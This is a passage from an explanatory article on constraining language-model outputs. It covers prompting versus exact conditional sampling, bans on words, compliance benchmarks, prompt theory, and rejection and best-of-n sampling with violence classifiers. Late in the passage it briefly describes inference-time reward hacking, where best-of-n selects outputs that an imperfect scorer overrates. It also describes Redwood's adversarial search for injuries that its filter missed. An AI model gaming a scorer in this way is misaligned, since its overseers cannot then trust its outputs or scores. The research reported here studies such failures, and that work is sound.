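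Combining the methods gave the best results. Kim and colleagues first drew 10,000 texts from the prompted model, trained on the acceptable ones, and continued with DPG. This raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416 (roughly 180 times) for "amazing", with a remaining distortion of 0.633 nats, and from 0.005 to 0.306 (roughly 60 times) for happy endings. Prompting was a poor substitute for the exact conditional distribution but a very good source of early training examples.

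The loss of variety under prompting was measured in two ways. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set of 100 with the other 99 and scores the overlap in runs of five consecutive words. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of what the texts are about. Higher values mean less variety on both measures.

| Condition and measure | Exact conditional distribution | DPG, then filtering | Prompting, then filtering |
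| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Amazing", Self-BLEU | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| "Amazing", semantic similarity | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Happy ending, Self-BLEU | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
| Happy ending, semantic similarity | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

Kim and colleagues also tried "restaurant" and "world", and these words came too early in the prompted texts, just as "amazing" had. The wording may be partly responsible, since the prompt specified the next sentence rather than position 25. The prompted stories likewise turned positive too soon. In one story from the trained model, the uncle's family buys him medicine and treats him, and he ends up healthy and grateful. In a prompted one, the narrator just hopes that he will get better and wishes everybody luck. The prompted stories probably turned positive early because a text introduced with "This is a happy ending story:", one of the prompts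 used, tends to be cheerful from the start, whereas the condition concerned only the last sentence.

Both models are small and old, and neither was trained to follow instructions, so these experiments are evidence about prompting a base model. To run a similar test on an instruction-tuned model, one could ask it for a story many times, keep the stories that happen to be non-violent, and compare them with what it writes when asked for a story without violence. No one seems to have published such a test on a recent model.

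Some indirect evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger models. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies the wording of a constraint into its text more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 does, and Llama-3.3 70B more than Llama-3 8B, but that OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano copies more than the larger GPT-5 Mini. A model that copies words from the request will favour acceptable texts that contain those words.

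*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect a loss of variety. It models a language model's next-token probabilities as a ranking in which each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one above it. Suppose the top ten tokens are valid and the rest are not. Limiting the chance of an invalid token to 1 percent requires a fraction of about 0.63, which gives the top token 37 percent of the valid probability. Limiting it to 0.01 percent requires a fraction of about 0.40, which gives the top token 60 percent. The losses of variety at each token add up over the length of the text.

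The argument assumes that the model can avoid invalid tokens only by making its whole distribution steeper. The exact conditional distribution, however, can rule out a token without favouring the most likely tokens. The theorem therefore leaves open how well the assumption describes trained models.

### Instructions that forbid something

An instruction not to do something usually names the thing it forbids. If naming a word makes a model more likely to write it, an instruction to avoid that word may have the opposite effect.

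Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Each of the 2,500 prompts had a natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured the probability of that word before adding any restriction, then told the model not to use the word and sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in all.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Share of answers that used it despite the ban |
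| --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.8 or above | 44% |

Under the exact conditional distribution, every figure in the right-hand column would be zero. The ban still helps a great deal. In the bottom row, the model would have given the forbidden answer at least 80 percent of the time without the ban.

To find out why bans fail, Rana looked at the model's most probable answer to each prompt, which broke the ban in 624 cases. The ban had raised the forbidden word's probability in 27 percent of these failures, as one would expect if naming a word primes the model to use it. It had lowered the probability noticeably but not enough in 40 percent, and had made little difference in the other 33 percent. The ban had also raised the word's probability in 13 percent of the successes, so a rise does not guarantee failure. Priming does occur,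 and it is typical of the few failures with words that were improbable to begin with, but it explains only a minority of failures overall.

The model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens) went more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes. Greater attention to the forbidden word, another popular explanation, therefore does not explain the failures. These figures come from the corrected version of Rana's paper, for which Rana reran all the experiments. In the first version, Rana had not checked the successes and had made several other errors, including using a faulty measure of the word's probability.

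The task also makes compliance unusually hard, because the model may answer with only one word and the ban removes the right one. A model asked for a story without the word "blood" has thousands of good ways to continue. Rana's top row is probably the better guide to such requests, since any particular word is improbable at most points in a story. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports a similar figure for GPT-4o, by now an old model. It avoided forbidden keywords 95 percent of the time when that was the only instruction, and it always left out commas when told to. It was much worse at writing a required number of sentences, succeeding 73 percent of the time.

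Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested whether telling a language model not to mention a word can make the word more likely, as people may think of a white bear more often after being told not to. They gave nine open models prompts that named a topic, banned a word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text, then measured the probability of the banned word. In most of the models, that probability was higher soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text. Text related to the topic produced the strongest rebound and repetitive text the weakest.

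This is weaker evidence against prohibitions than it sounds. The baseline was the same model's average after the longest stretches of text, so the study compares a recent ban with a distant one. Models tend to repeat words that have just occurred, so a recent request to *include* the word might well have had the same effect. Mann and colleagues did construct matching prompts without the ban, which would make a better baseline, but their main results do not use them. They also measured probabilities and did not let the models write. A rise of ten bits can raise a word's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model will still hardly ever write it. The largest instruction-tuned model in the test, GPT-OSS-20B, showed almost no rebound.

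In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which the player describes a word without using five closely related ones. The game is a hard test because the forbidden words are the ones that first come to mind. Both models produced far more valid descriptions when the prompt named the forbidden words. Gemma-3-4B went from 34.0 percent of the 194 cards to 91.2 percent. GPT-OSS-20B went from 24.7 to 72.2 percent when it had to answer at once, and reached 97.4 percent when it could reason first.

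The gain from reasoning fits the theorem by Lin and colleagues that hidden text can make a model more powerful when it comes before the visible text. Drafting a description first lets a model check whether its wording leads to a forbidden word before it commits to any visible text.

However, the prompted descriptions were harder for a guesser model to guess from than those Candussio and colleagues produced by blocking the forbidden words during generation. With Gemma-3-4B as both player and guesser, the right answer was among the guesser's ten most probable tokens for 11.3 percent of the prompted descriptions and 17.0 percent of those produced by blocking. They suggest that the prompted model becomes overcautious and says too little. If so, the prompt also prevented many descriptions that would have followed the rules.

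### How often recent models comply

Instruction-following benchmarks measure how often a model meets a condition, which is what Jermyn's reader had in mind. They don't test the stricter reading of "express", because they score each answer separately without checking which acceptable answers are missing.

Recent models usually follow a single condition on tone or content when it is described in words. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requirements such as keeping to a persona or staying within a subject, and the models met 90.6 percent of them. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models keep to the topics and opinions a developer has permitted when a user then pushes for something else. Averaged over 32 models, the developer's limits held 93.8 percent of the time. This task is fairly close to Jermyn's example of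 a text that never involves violence, since the model has to keep out a whole kind of content.

Models succeed less often when several conditions have to hold at once. The tasks on tone and content in *ComplexIF* combine 6.8 requirements on average, and the models met all of them in only 53.0 to 76.5 percent of tasks. The success rate fell from 75.7 percent for tasks with up to three requirements to 28.3 percent for tasks with 15 to 20, mainly because the models had more chances to miss one. Individual requirements were not much harder to meet when combined with others.

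Requirements of form were even harder to meet. When Xu and colleagues asked for things like a keyword at an exact position, the models met 37.5 percent of the individual requirements, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 48.4 percent of the tasks. Reasoning helped here too, raising Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 percent. All the tasks were feasible, because Xu and colleagues kept only those that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts.

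*IFHierBench* (2026) finds a steeper decline when instructions are nested. GPT-5.5's score fell from 86.7 percent without nesting to 35.3 percent at the third level, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 78.7 to 22.7 percent.

The results in *LIFT* bear most directly on conditions that cover a whole text. Goldstein and colleagues had models draft documents in two settings. In one, each constraint applied to a single section, such as a requirement that the history section be in German. In the other, there were far fewer constraints, and each applied to the whole document. They scored the models by the weighted share of constraints met.

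| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Strong models score lower on whole documents than on sections, but something other than ability may be lowering their scores. GPT-5 nano, in the last row, is a much weaker model, yet it does better on whole documents than on sections and matches GPT-5.5 on whole documents. Contradictory constraints may be one cause. Goldstein and colleagues did not check the constraints in a task against one another, and contradictions are more likely when all of them apply to the same text.

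A condition like non-violence is harder to satisfy in a longer text, even if the model is no more likely to break it in later passages. Suppose a model keeps each passage of a story peaceful with probability 0.999, independently of the others. A story of 100 passages will then be entirely peaceful about 90 percent of the time, and a story of 1,000 passages about 37 percent of the time.

There are few direct measurements on long outputs, and most concern older models. Kutomanov describes LongGenBench, a 2024 test in which a model writes up to 32,000 tokens and must meet requirements at particular places in the text. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B met 24.0 percent of them, and about 45 percent of the long answers in the test degenerated into repetition. A newer test, SEQUOR (2026), uses 50-turn conversations. Accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11 percent between the first turn and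 the last, and accuracy on several constraints at once by more than 38 percent. Xu and colleagues found no such decline, but their conversations had at most ten turns.

Models may follow prohibitions more reliably than other instructions when they also have a second task to do. Kutomanov reports an experiment by Mittal (2026) in which models had to follow instructions about form while solving, for example, a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance with requirements for the end of the answer fell by up to 50 percent, while compliance with prohibitions hardly fell.

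All of these percentages also depend on the checker. No program can decide whether a text keeps to a friendly tone, so researchers usually have another language model judge this. Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same answers, and the choice of judge changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average but barely affected the ranking. One of the judges, Claude Opus 4.6, had also written the tasks on tone and content and came first on them.

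The gap can be much larger. In work by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov cites, a judge model rated 65.7 percent of answers as meeting all ten of their instructions, while a program that checked the same instructions passed 21.3 percent. Programs can also misgrade answers. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low partly because it often left out the tags that should have marked its answer, so the program graded its reasoning instead.

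Even with a perfect checker, a score would hold only for the wording tested. Dong and colleagues gave models several versions of each task, some paraphrased and others with a restructured constraint or a distracting addition. They counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded on every version. Scores fell by 18.3 percent for GPT-5, the most robust model they tested, and by as much as 61.8 percent for others.

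## What the best possible prompt can achieve

If a paraphrase can change whether a model complies, a failure may only mean that the prompt was poorly worded. But if even the best possible prompt fails, the user needs another method. Nobody can try every prompt on a large model, so the evidence comes mostly from proofs and from models small enough to test exhaustively.

### A prompt as evidence about the source

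Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from how a model learns. Its training texts come from many sources, such as different authors or kinds of document. Nothing tells the model which source produced a given text, so the best way to predict the next token is to infer the source from the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a source after a prompt is

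P(source | prompt) ∝ P(source) · P(prompt | source),

where P(source) is the source's share of the training data. The ideal predictor averages the forecasts of all the sources, weighted by these probabilities. Training that minimizes next-token error pushes a network towards this ideal, and small networks can come very close to it.

On this account, a prompt only changes the weights of the sources. If the target is a single source from the training data, a good prompt exists, because a long enough sample of that source makes all the others improbable. If the target is a mixture of sources, there may be no good prompt, because evidence that rules out the unwanted sources tends to rule out all but one of the wanted ones too. There may also be no good prompt for a target unlike anything in the training data, because no weighting of the known sources can imitate it.

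### A model trained on coins

Genewein and colleagues tested this on two small networks, a transformer and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), that they trained on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads, a formula known as Laplace's rule.

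Suppose the network should now imitate one coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. A prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads would work. The forecast probability of heads becomes 201/1,002, or 0.201, and ten heads in a row would raise it only to 0.209. A short prompt is less effective. With six flips, one head gives a forecast of 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125, and either forecast shifts quickly as new flips arrive. Genewein and colleagues searched all 64 six-flip prompts and found none that reached the optimum.

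A longer prompt does not help with a mixture. Suppose each sequence comes from a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with each coin equally likely. After ten heads, the 0.8 coin is about a million times as likely as the 0.2 coin, so the correct probability of heads on the next flip is very close to 0.8. The trained predictor gives 11/12, or about 0.92, because it still allows for coins that land heads even more often. The table also shows the results of Laplace's rule for two balanced prompts.

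| Flips seen after the prompt | Right forecast | No prompt | Prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails | Prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 40 heads, 10 tails | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The short balanced prompt nearly corrects the forecast after ten heads but makes the forecast after one head less accurate. The long balanced prompt makes the predictor treat the coin as fair. The target requires a belief with peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, but the predictor starts with a flat belief, and any sequence of flips turns that into a belief with a single peak.

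The trained networks behaved as the theory predicts. Genewein and colleagues tried ordinary tokens and three kinds of trained vectors as prompts, and none reached the optimum for the mixture. Lengthening the prompt from 6 to 25 positions did not change this. Retraining all the weights did reach the optimum. LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to the weight matrices, also reached it on the transformer. Two methods that adjusted only the outer layers reached it on the LSTM.

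A user who only wants to generate sequences can do so more easily by choosing at random between two long prompts, one with 20 percent heads and one with 80 percent. More generally, a random choice among prompts can reproduce any condition. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) suggest combining prompted predictors in a similar way, with each predictor devoted to one coin.

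The limit also depends on the training data. If a model was trained only on flips of two coins, with probabilities of heads of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both coins equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also describe a model trained on texts made of several segments, each drawn separately from a mixture. A prompt made of such segments can bring the model's predictions close to the mixture, though predicting longer texts accurately requires longer prompts. They call these constructions somewhat artificial. But an anthology is roughly this kind of text, so the coin result does not show that prompting a language model for a mixture must fail.

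### Finding the best prompt

Even when a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt made of ordinary tokens is NP-hard if the prompt's length can grow no faster than some power of the answers' length. They build a transformer around a logical formula so that a good prompt exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The problem is NP-hard even for a single question with a single desired answer. As with the earlier hardness results, the proof concerns specially built models.

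Wenliang and colleagues avoided the search problem by using prompts of at most 15 coin flips, which let them test every possible prompt. The best prompts were often surprising. In one case, a predictor trained on flips from two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.7, had to imitate the 0.7 coin. The best prompt was all heads, even though the 0.7 coin would rarely produce that sequence. This is because ten heads make the 0.7 coin about 276,000 times as likely as the other coin, while a more typical mix of seven heads and three tails makes it only about 340 times as likely.

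The same happened when the researchers trained predictors on records of players of varying skill, who chose repeatedly between two slot machines. The best prompts for getting skilled play worked better than the obvious choice, a sample of an expert's play, and needed only a quarter of the length to earn the same return. These prompts showed a player who hardly explored and mostly stayed with the machine that paid.

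These results suggest that a natural prompt can fail where a strange one would succeed. A user who doesn't know the training data has little chance of guessing the strange prompt, and searching for it with example data is unreliable. In several of the coin experiments, different samples led to different "best" prompts, and more data did not always help. But many of these prompts were almost equally good, so picking the wrong one often reduced accuracy only slightly. The main drawback was that people could learn little from the wording of the winning prompt.

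### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues also explain why no transformer can give every possible set of answers with prompts of polynomial length. Long answers require long prompts because there are too few short prompts to produce them all. But as a prompt grows, the question takes up a smaller part of the input, and the model's outputs for certain pairs of questions become more alike. Eventually, no prompt can make the model answer both questions correctly if the answers should differ.

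As the answer grows much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades until the average error per token is about the same as without a prompt. When the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. For at least some transformers and tasks, a prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's avoids both problems.

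Both failures begin beyond some length that depends on the model and may exceed a real model's context window. The theorems also measure success by whether the model gives particular answers. A short prompt can't specify a particular novel, but someone who asks for a peaceful novel will accept any of a huge number of them.

### Prompts as programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, construct a single transformer of fixed size and prove that it can compute anything a computer can, if it gets the right prompt. In technical terms, prompting this transformer is Turing-complete.

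The prompt is a program in a very simple language. It works on two infinite tapes of zeros and ones, and its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position, or halt. The transformer runs the program by writing a record of each step, from which it can reconstruct the contents of the tapes. When the program halts, a fixed decoding rule extracts the answer.

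Qiu and colleagues' result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' because the two rest on different assumptions. Qiu and colleagues replace the usual attention mechanism, which spreads some weight over every earlier token, with one that can put all its weight on a single token, so a long prompt no longer drowns out the question. They also let the model write as much intermediate work as it needs, whereas Yu and colleagues score the answer that directly follows the question. These assumptions matter more than the special construction of Qiu and colleagues' transformer, which Yu and colleagues point out. The construction alone can't explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues' theorem covers every transformer of the standard kind.

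In principle, a prompt for such a transformer could produce the exact conditional distribution. The prompt would encode a program that simulates a language model, uses random digits from the input to draw texts, and discards them until one meets the condition. Qiu and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their theorem for any model and condition that a computer can handle. If the condition is rarely met, the program would still need many draws. Their theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, and it does not show that training on ordinary text produces a transformer that can run such programs.

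### What soft prompts add

The reader who objected to Jermyn's post cited a result on soft prompts, arguing that if these match fine-tuning in large models, the limits of prompting may only show how poor people are at designing prompts. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) reported the result in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They left the weights of T5, a family of Google models, unchanged and adjusted only the soft prompt's vectors, using gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network's weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, this did as well as retraining the whole model once the model had 11 billion weights.

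The result doesn't refute Jermyn's claim. An ordinary prompt can only select vectors that the model already has for its tokens, while a soft prompt can use any vectors. Five such vectors in the largest T5 model contain 20,480 adjustable numbers. Lester and colleagues looked for the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector and found clusters of related words, but the sequences as a whole made little sense. A soft prompt is therefore a small set of trained numbers placed in the input, and its success is weak evidence of what the best prompt in words can achieve. SuperGLUE also scores mostly short answers as right or wrong, so it doesn't test whether a soft prompt keeps long texts in their original proportions.

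In the coin experiments, a soft prompt of six vectors made both networks imitate the single 0.2 coin perfectly, which no sequence of six flips could do. Petrov, Torr and Bibi found a similar difference in LLaMA-7B, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. They tried every token as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they adjusted a single vector instead, they got 46,812 different ten-token texts without searching exhaustively.

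But soft prompts can't do everything that fine-tuning can. Petrov and colleagues trace this limit to the attention mechanism. Suppose one word gives 60 percent of its attention to a second word and 20 percent to a third. A soft prompt can draw off half of this attention, leaving 30 and 10 percent, but the ratio is still three to one. Apart from this scaling, the prompt can only add its own contribution to the layer's output. Fine-tuning changes the weights that determine the ratio.

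To test this, they trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, which taught it to look for the smallest number first. Fine-tuning could then teach it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning, a stronger relative of soft prompting that inserts trained vectors at every layer, could not. They conclude that prefix-tuning and soft prompting can bring out or combine skills a model already has but can't teach it a completely new one. This limit is probably less strict for large models, because in a deep network the prompt's contribution to one layer alters the input to the next and can change the attention there. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related result for transformers with one layer. A soft prompt can't teach them some very small sets of examples, and the number of trainable vectors is not the only obstacle.

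Work on untrained networks only appears to contradict this. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt. The network imitates a classical statistical method that averages known values of the function, giving more weight to those near the query. The prompt has to supply all the information about the function, and greater accuracy requires longer prompts, larger vectors or a wider network. Petrov and colleagues make the same point about their own constructions, in which the soft prompt works as a lookup table. They add that trained transformers don't normally work this way.

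### From coins to stories

Only one test in these studies, on film reviews, concerns Jermyn's examples. Applying the results to those examples requires several assumptions, first that a real language model behaves like the ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues warn that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can make a real model behave differently. Their account also describes a base model, not an instruction-tuned one.

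A second inference is that the exact conditional distribution resembles the coin mixture. Under the Bayesian account, the condition changes the weights of the sources just as a prompt does:

P(source | condition) ∝ P(source) · P(condition | source).

A prompt gets these weights right only if it favours each source exactly as strongly as the condition does. For positive sentiment, the sources include love letters, advertisements and obituaries of well-liked people. It seems unlikely that any short prompt is equally good evidence for all of them, but nobody has proved that none exists.

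The test on film reviews is the closest evidence on sentiment. Wenliang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on reviews from the film site IMDB and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many prompts meant to introduce positive or negative reviews. They then measured how well each prompt helped the models predict real reviews, so a prompt scored higher the better it matched the whole range of reviews. The best prompt did not always have the same sentiment as the reviews it was supposed to introduce, and it differed between models. The search rarely identified the best candidate with 250 reviews and needed about 1,700 to find it half the time. The study compared only the prompts that Gemini had written, so it does not show how closely the best possible prompt would match the reviews.

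The coin model suggests a different problem for violence, which a prompt can keep out of a story only if the model has learned from sources that leave it out, such as children's books. If tails stands for violence, the condition is that the next ten flips contain no tails. After a prompt of 1,000 heads, the predictor trained on all coins would meet this condition 99 percent of the time, because its training data includes coins that almost never land tails. If no coin in training had landed heads more than 90 percent of the time, the success rate could not exceed 35 percent, however long the prompt. Applying this result to stories is also an inference, since a story is not a series of independent flips.

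Collections of chess games are about as distinct from other text as any source can be, so the Bayesian account predicts that a prompt for a legal game will work well if the model has learned the rules. If the conclusions of Petrov and colleagues carry over to large models, a prompt can make up for rules the model has not learned only by supplying them. A prompt for a legal game would still miss the games that occur inside other kinds of text.

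## Discarding texts that fail: the absence of violence

When no prompt reliably keeps violence out of a story, a user can leave the prompt alone and throw the violent stories away. The basic procedure, rejection sampling, has three steps:

1. Draw a whole text from the model.
2. Check whether it meets the condition.
3. If it does, output it. If it doesn't, discard it and go back to step 1.

The accepted texts follow the exact conditional distribution. An acceptable text x is accepted on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail, which has probability (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹, and the next draw is x, which has probability p(x). Multiplying these probabilities and summing over all k gives p(x)/Z, the conditional probability of x. The average number of draws is 1/Z.

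Half of the two-word stories about battles and picnics are peaceful, so getting a peaceful one takes two draws on average. One in ten accepted stories opens with "Battle", which is the correct share, and discarding the violent stories achieves this without computing any continuation probabilities.

Rejection sampling can therefore work even when the exact next-token probabilities are too hard to compute. In the version of Pachet and Roy's construction without zero probabilities, the model produces the required length at least a tenth of the time, so ten draws are enough on average. The accepted texts appear in the correct proportions, even though computing the acceptance rate exactly is #P-hard. In this case, the difficulty affects only methods that must choose every token correctly without starting over.

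Discarding texts that fail is prohibitively expensive when the condition is rare. If one text in a million passes, a user needs an average of a million draws to get one that does, and there is a 37 percent chance that the first million all fail. Being 99 percent sure of getting an acceptable text requires allowing for 4.6 million draws. At 500 tokens per text, each accepted text takes an average of half a billion tokens, which costs $500 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens.

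More elaborate samplers don't necessarily help. Kim and colleagues tried independent Metropolis–Hastings, a random walk from one acceptable text to another. The walk can use drafts from a prompted or fine-tuned model and still converge on the exact conditional distribution. But each step takes at least as much computation as a full run of rejection sampling on those drafts, and the walk converged very slowly.

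For a graded condition, the only change is to accept a text x with probability c(x). For positive sentiment, one could show each text to a single randomly chosen reader and keep it if that reader rates it positive.

### Keeping the best of several texts

Best-of-n sampling draws n texts, scores each one and keeps the text with the highest score. The number of texts is fixed in advance, but the one it keeps may still fail the condition.

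Researchers have often given the KL divergence between the winners and the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of draws. To derive this, they rank all possible texts by score on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner's rank u then has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n for the winner, this gives the formula above, which comes to 1.4 nats for 10 draws and 3.6 nats for 100.

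Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is accurate as long as the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice in n draws. Their counterexample is a model with two equally probable outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

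If the score is pass or fail and ties are broken at random, best-of-n behaves much like rejection sampling with a limit on the number of draws. The acceptable texts keep their original proportions, and a failing text is returned only when all n draws fail. With ten draws of the two-word stories, that happens about once in a thousand runs.

A finer score changes the proportions. Suppose a scorer rates peaceful picnic stories as slightly safer than peaceful battle stories, and both as safer than any violent story. A peaceful battle story is then selected only if none of the ten draws is a peaceful picnic story, so peaceful battle stories make up 0.16 percent of the selected stories, compared with 10 percent under the exact conditional distribution. Rejection sampling with a threshold below both scores would accept every peaceful story of either kind.

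Drawing more texts can also make the results worse when the scorer makes mistakes, because the winner is increasingly likely to be a text that the scorer overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n has this problem when n is large, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the point beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising. By contrast, extra draws don't change the share of mistakes among accepted texts when the pass mark is fixed.

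### When the checker makes mistakes

That share still has to be small. Nobody can read every draft, so a classifier usually labels which stories are violent. Rejection sampling then enforces the classifier's condition instead of the intended one.

Suppose 5 percent of a model's drafts are violent, and the classifier rejects 98 percent of these but also rejects 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, 5,000 are violent, and the classifier accepts 100 of them. It also accepts 85,500 of the 95,000 harmless drafts. About 0.12 percent of the accepted drafts are therefore violent, and the model has to write 1.17 drafts on average for each one accepted.

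The result depends on the model as well as the classifier. If half of the drafts were violent, 2.2 percent of the texts the same classifier accepted would be violent.

Wrongly rejecting harmless texts matters less for safety but can distort the proportions of those that remain. If the classifier rejected harmless texts at random, the rest would keep their proportions and the only effect would be some extra draws. Real classifiers are more likely to reject harmless texts that resemble violent ones, such as war stories in which nobody gets hurt. Suppose a classifier for the two-word stories catches all the violence but also rejects half of the peaceful stories that open with "Battle", which make up 10 percent of all peaceful stories. It wrongly rejects only 5 percent of peaceful stories, but the share of accepted stories that open with "Battle" falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent.

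### What counts as violence

Measuring either kind of error requires a definition of violence. For a 2022 project, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose the narrower condition that a story's next sentence injures nobody. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) counted a sentence as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal or made a known injury worse than expected. Injuries included illness and death, and had to begin before the sentence ended and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

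Commercial and open-source moderation systems define violent text differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team, describes a family of "guard" models, language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Their "violent" category covers both instructions for violence and depictions of it.

| Passage | Redwood's injury rule | Qwen3Guard's category "violent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
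| A character threatens to kill another | No, because no injury has begun | No, threats come under "unethical acts" |
| A soldier dies in a novel's battle scene | Yes | Yes, as a depiction of violence |
| A character dies of a fever | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Instructions for making a weapon | No, because nobody is hurt | Yes |
| "The comedian killed the audience" | No, on the natural reading | Not mentioned |

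*LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on multilingual moderation, instead counts threatening harassment as violence when it compares systems. A story in which one character threatens another could therefore pass one "no violence" filter and fail another, even if both filters apply their own rules correctly.

Reported and implied injuries are harder to classify even with a precise rule. In one text that Redwood's labellers marked as injurious, a character objects that another's hand is "your only one". The reader has to infer that the other hand is gone, and the loss may have happened long ago.

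Redwood had two people label each of 100,033 ordinary story excerpts, and they disagreed on 391, or 0.4 percent. This rate understates how hard the task was, because 97.6 percent of the excerpts contained no injury and most of those were presumably easy to label. There was about one disagreement for every six excerpts that did contain one. On texts that people had written to be hard for the classifier, the labellers disagreed 10.2 percent of the time.

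Qwen3Guard handles such cases with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. To find examples, the Qwen Team trained a strict and a lenient classifier and gave the label to texts on which the two disagreed. Users can treat controversial content as safe or unsafe, but the label doesn't give them a definition of violence that suits fiction.

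### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood's system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth that described no new injury. The candidates for the fourth sentence came from GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model the team had fine-tuned on fan fiction. A much smaller classifier, with 304 million weights, estimated the probability that each candidate contained an injury. The team trained each version of this classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. The system drew up to 100 candidates per prompt and output nothing if all failed.

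The classifier rejected any sentence whose estimated probability of injury was above roughly 0.2 percent. The team chose the strictest threshold that did not noticeably lower the quality of the accepted sentences. On the 100,033 ordinary excerpts, four versions of the classifier each missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

These counts do not directly give the failure rate of the whole system. A prompt from the middle of a sword fight may need dozens of draws, and each extra draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. Allowing for this, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that between one in 20,000 and one in 45,000 accepted sentences contained an injury, compared with about one in 41 without the filter. These estimates are rough because they are based on so few misses, and the team warned that the true rate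 could be substantially higher.

Readers compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones for 5,000 prompts and preferred the filtered sentence 49.2 to 49.6 percent of the time, depending on the version, so the filter barely harmed the quality of individual sentences. The comparison could not show whether some kinds of harmless sentence had become rare, which is plausible when a filter rejects a quarter of them.

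The team also had people search for injuries that the classifier missed, then trained it on what they found. After this training, people using a software tool took 26 minutes on average to find a new miss, up from 13 before. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change. Redwood had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, and later acknowledged that it had fallen well short.

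Much of the filter's reliability came from its strict threshold. The threshold also discarded a quarter of the harmless continuations, but most story openings have many, so enough remained. A strict threshold would be much less suitable for a task with only one good answer, because a false alarm would discard that answer.

### How accurate classifiers are now

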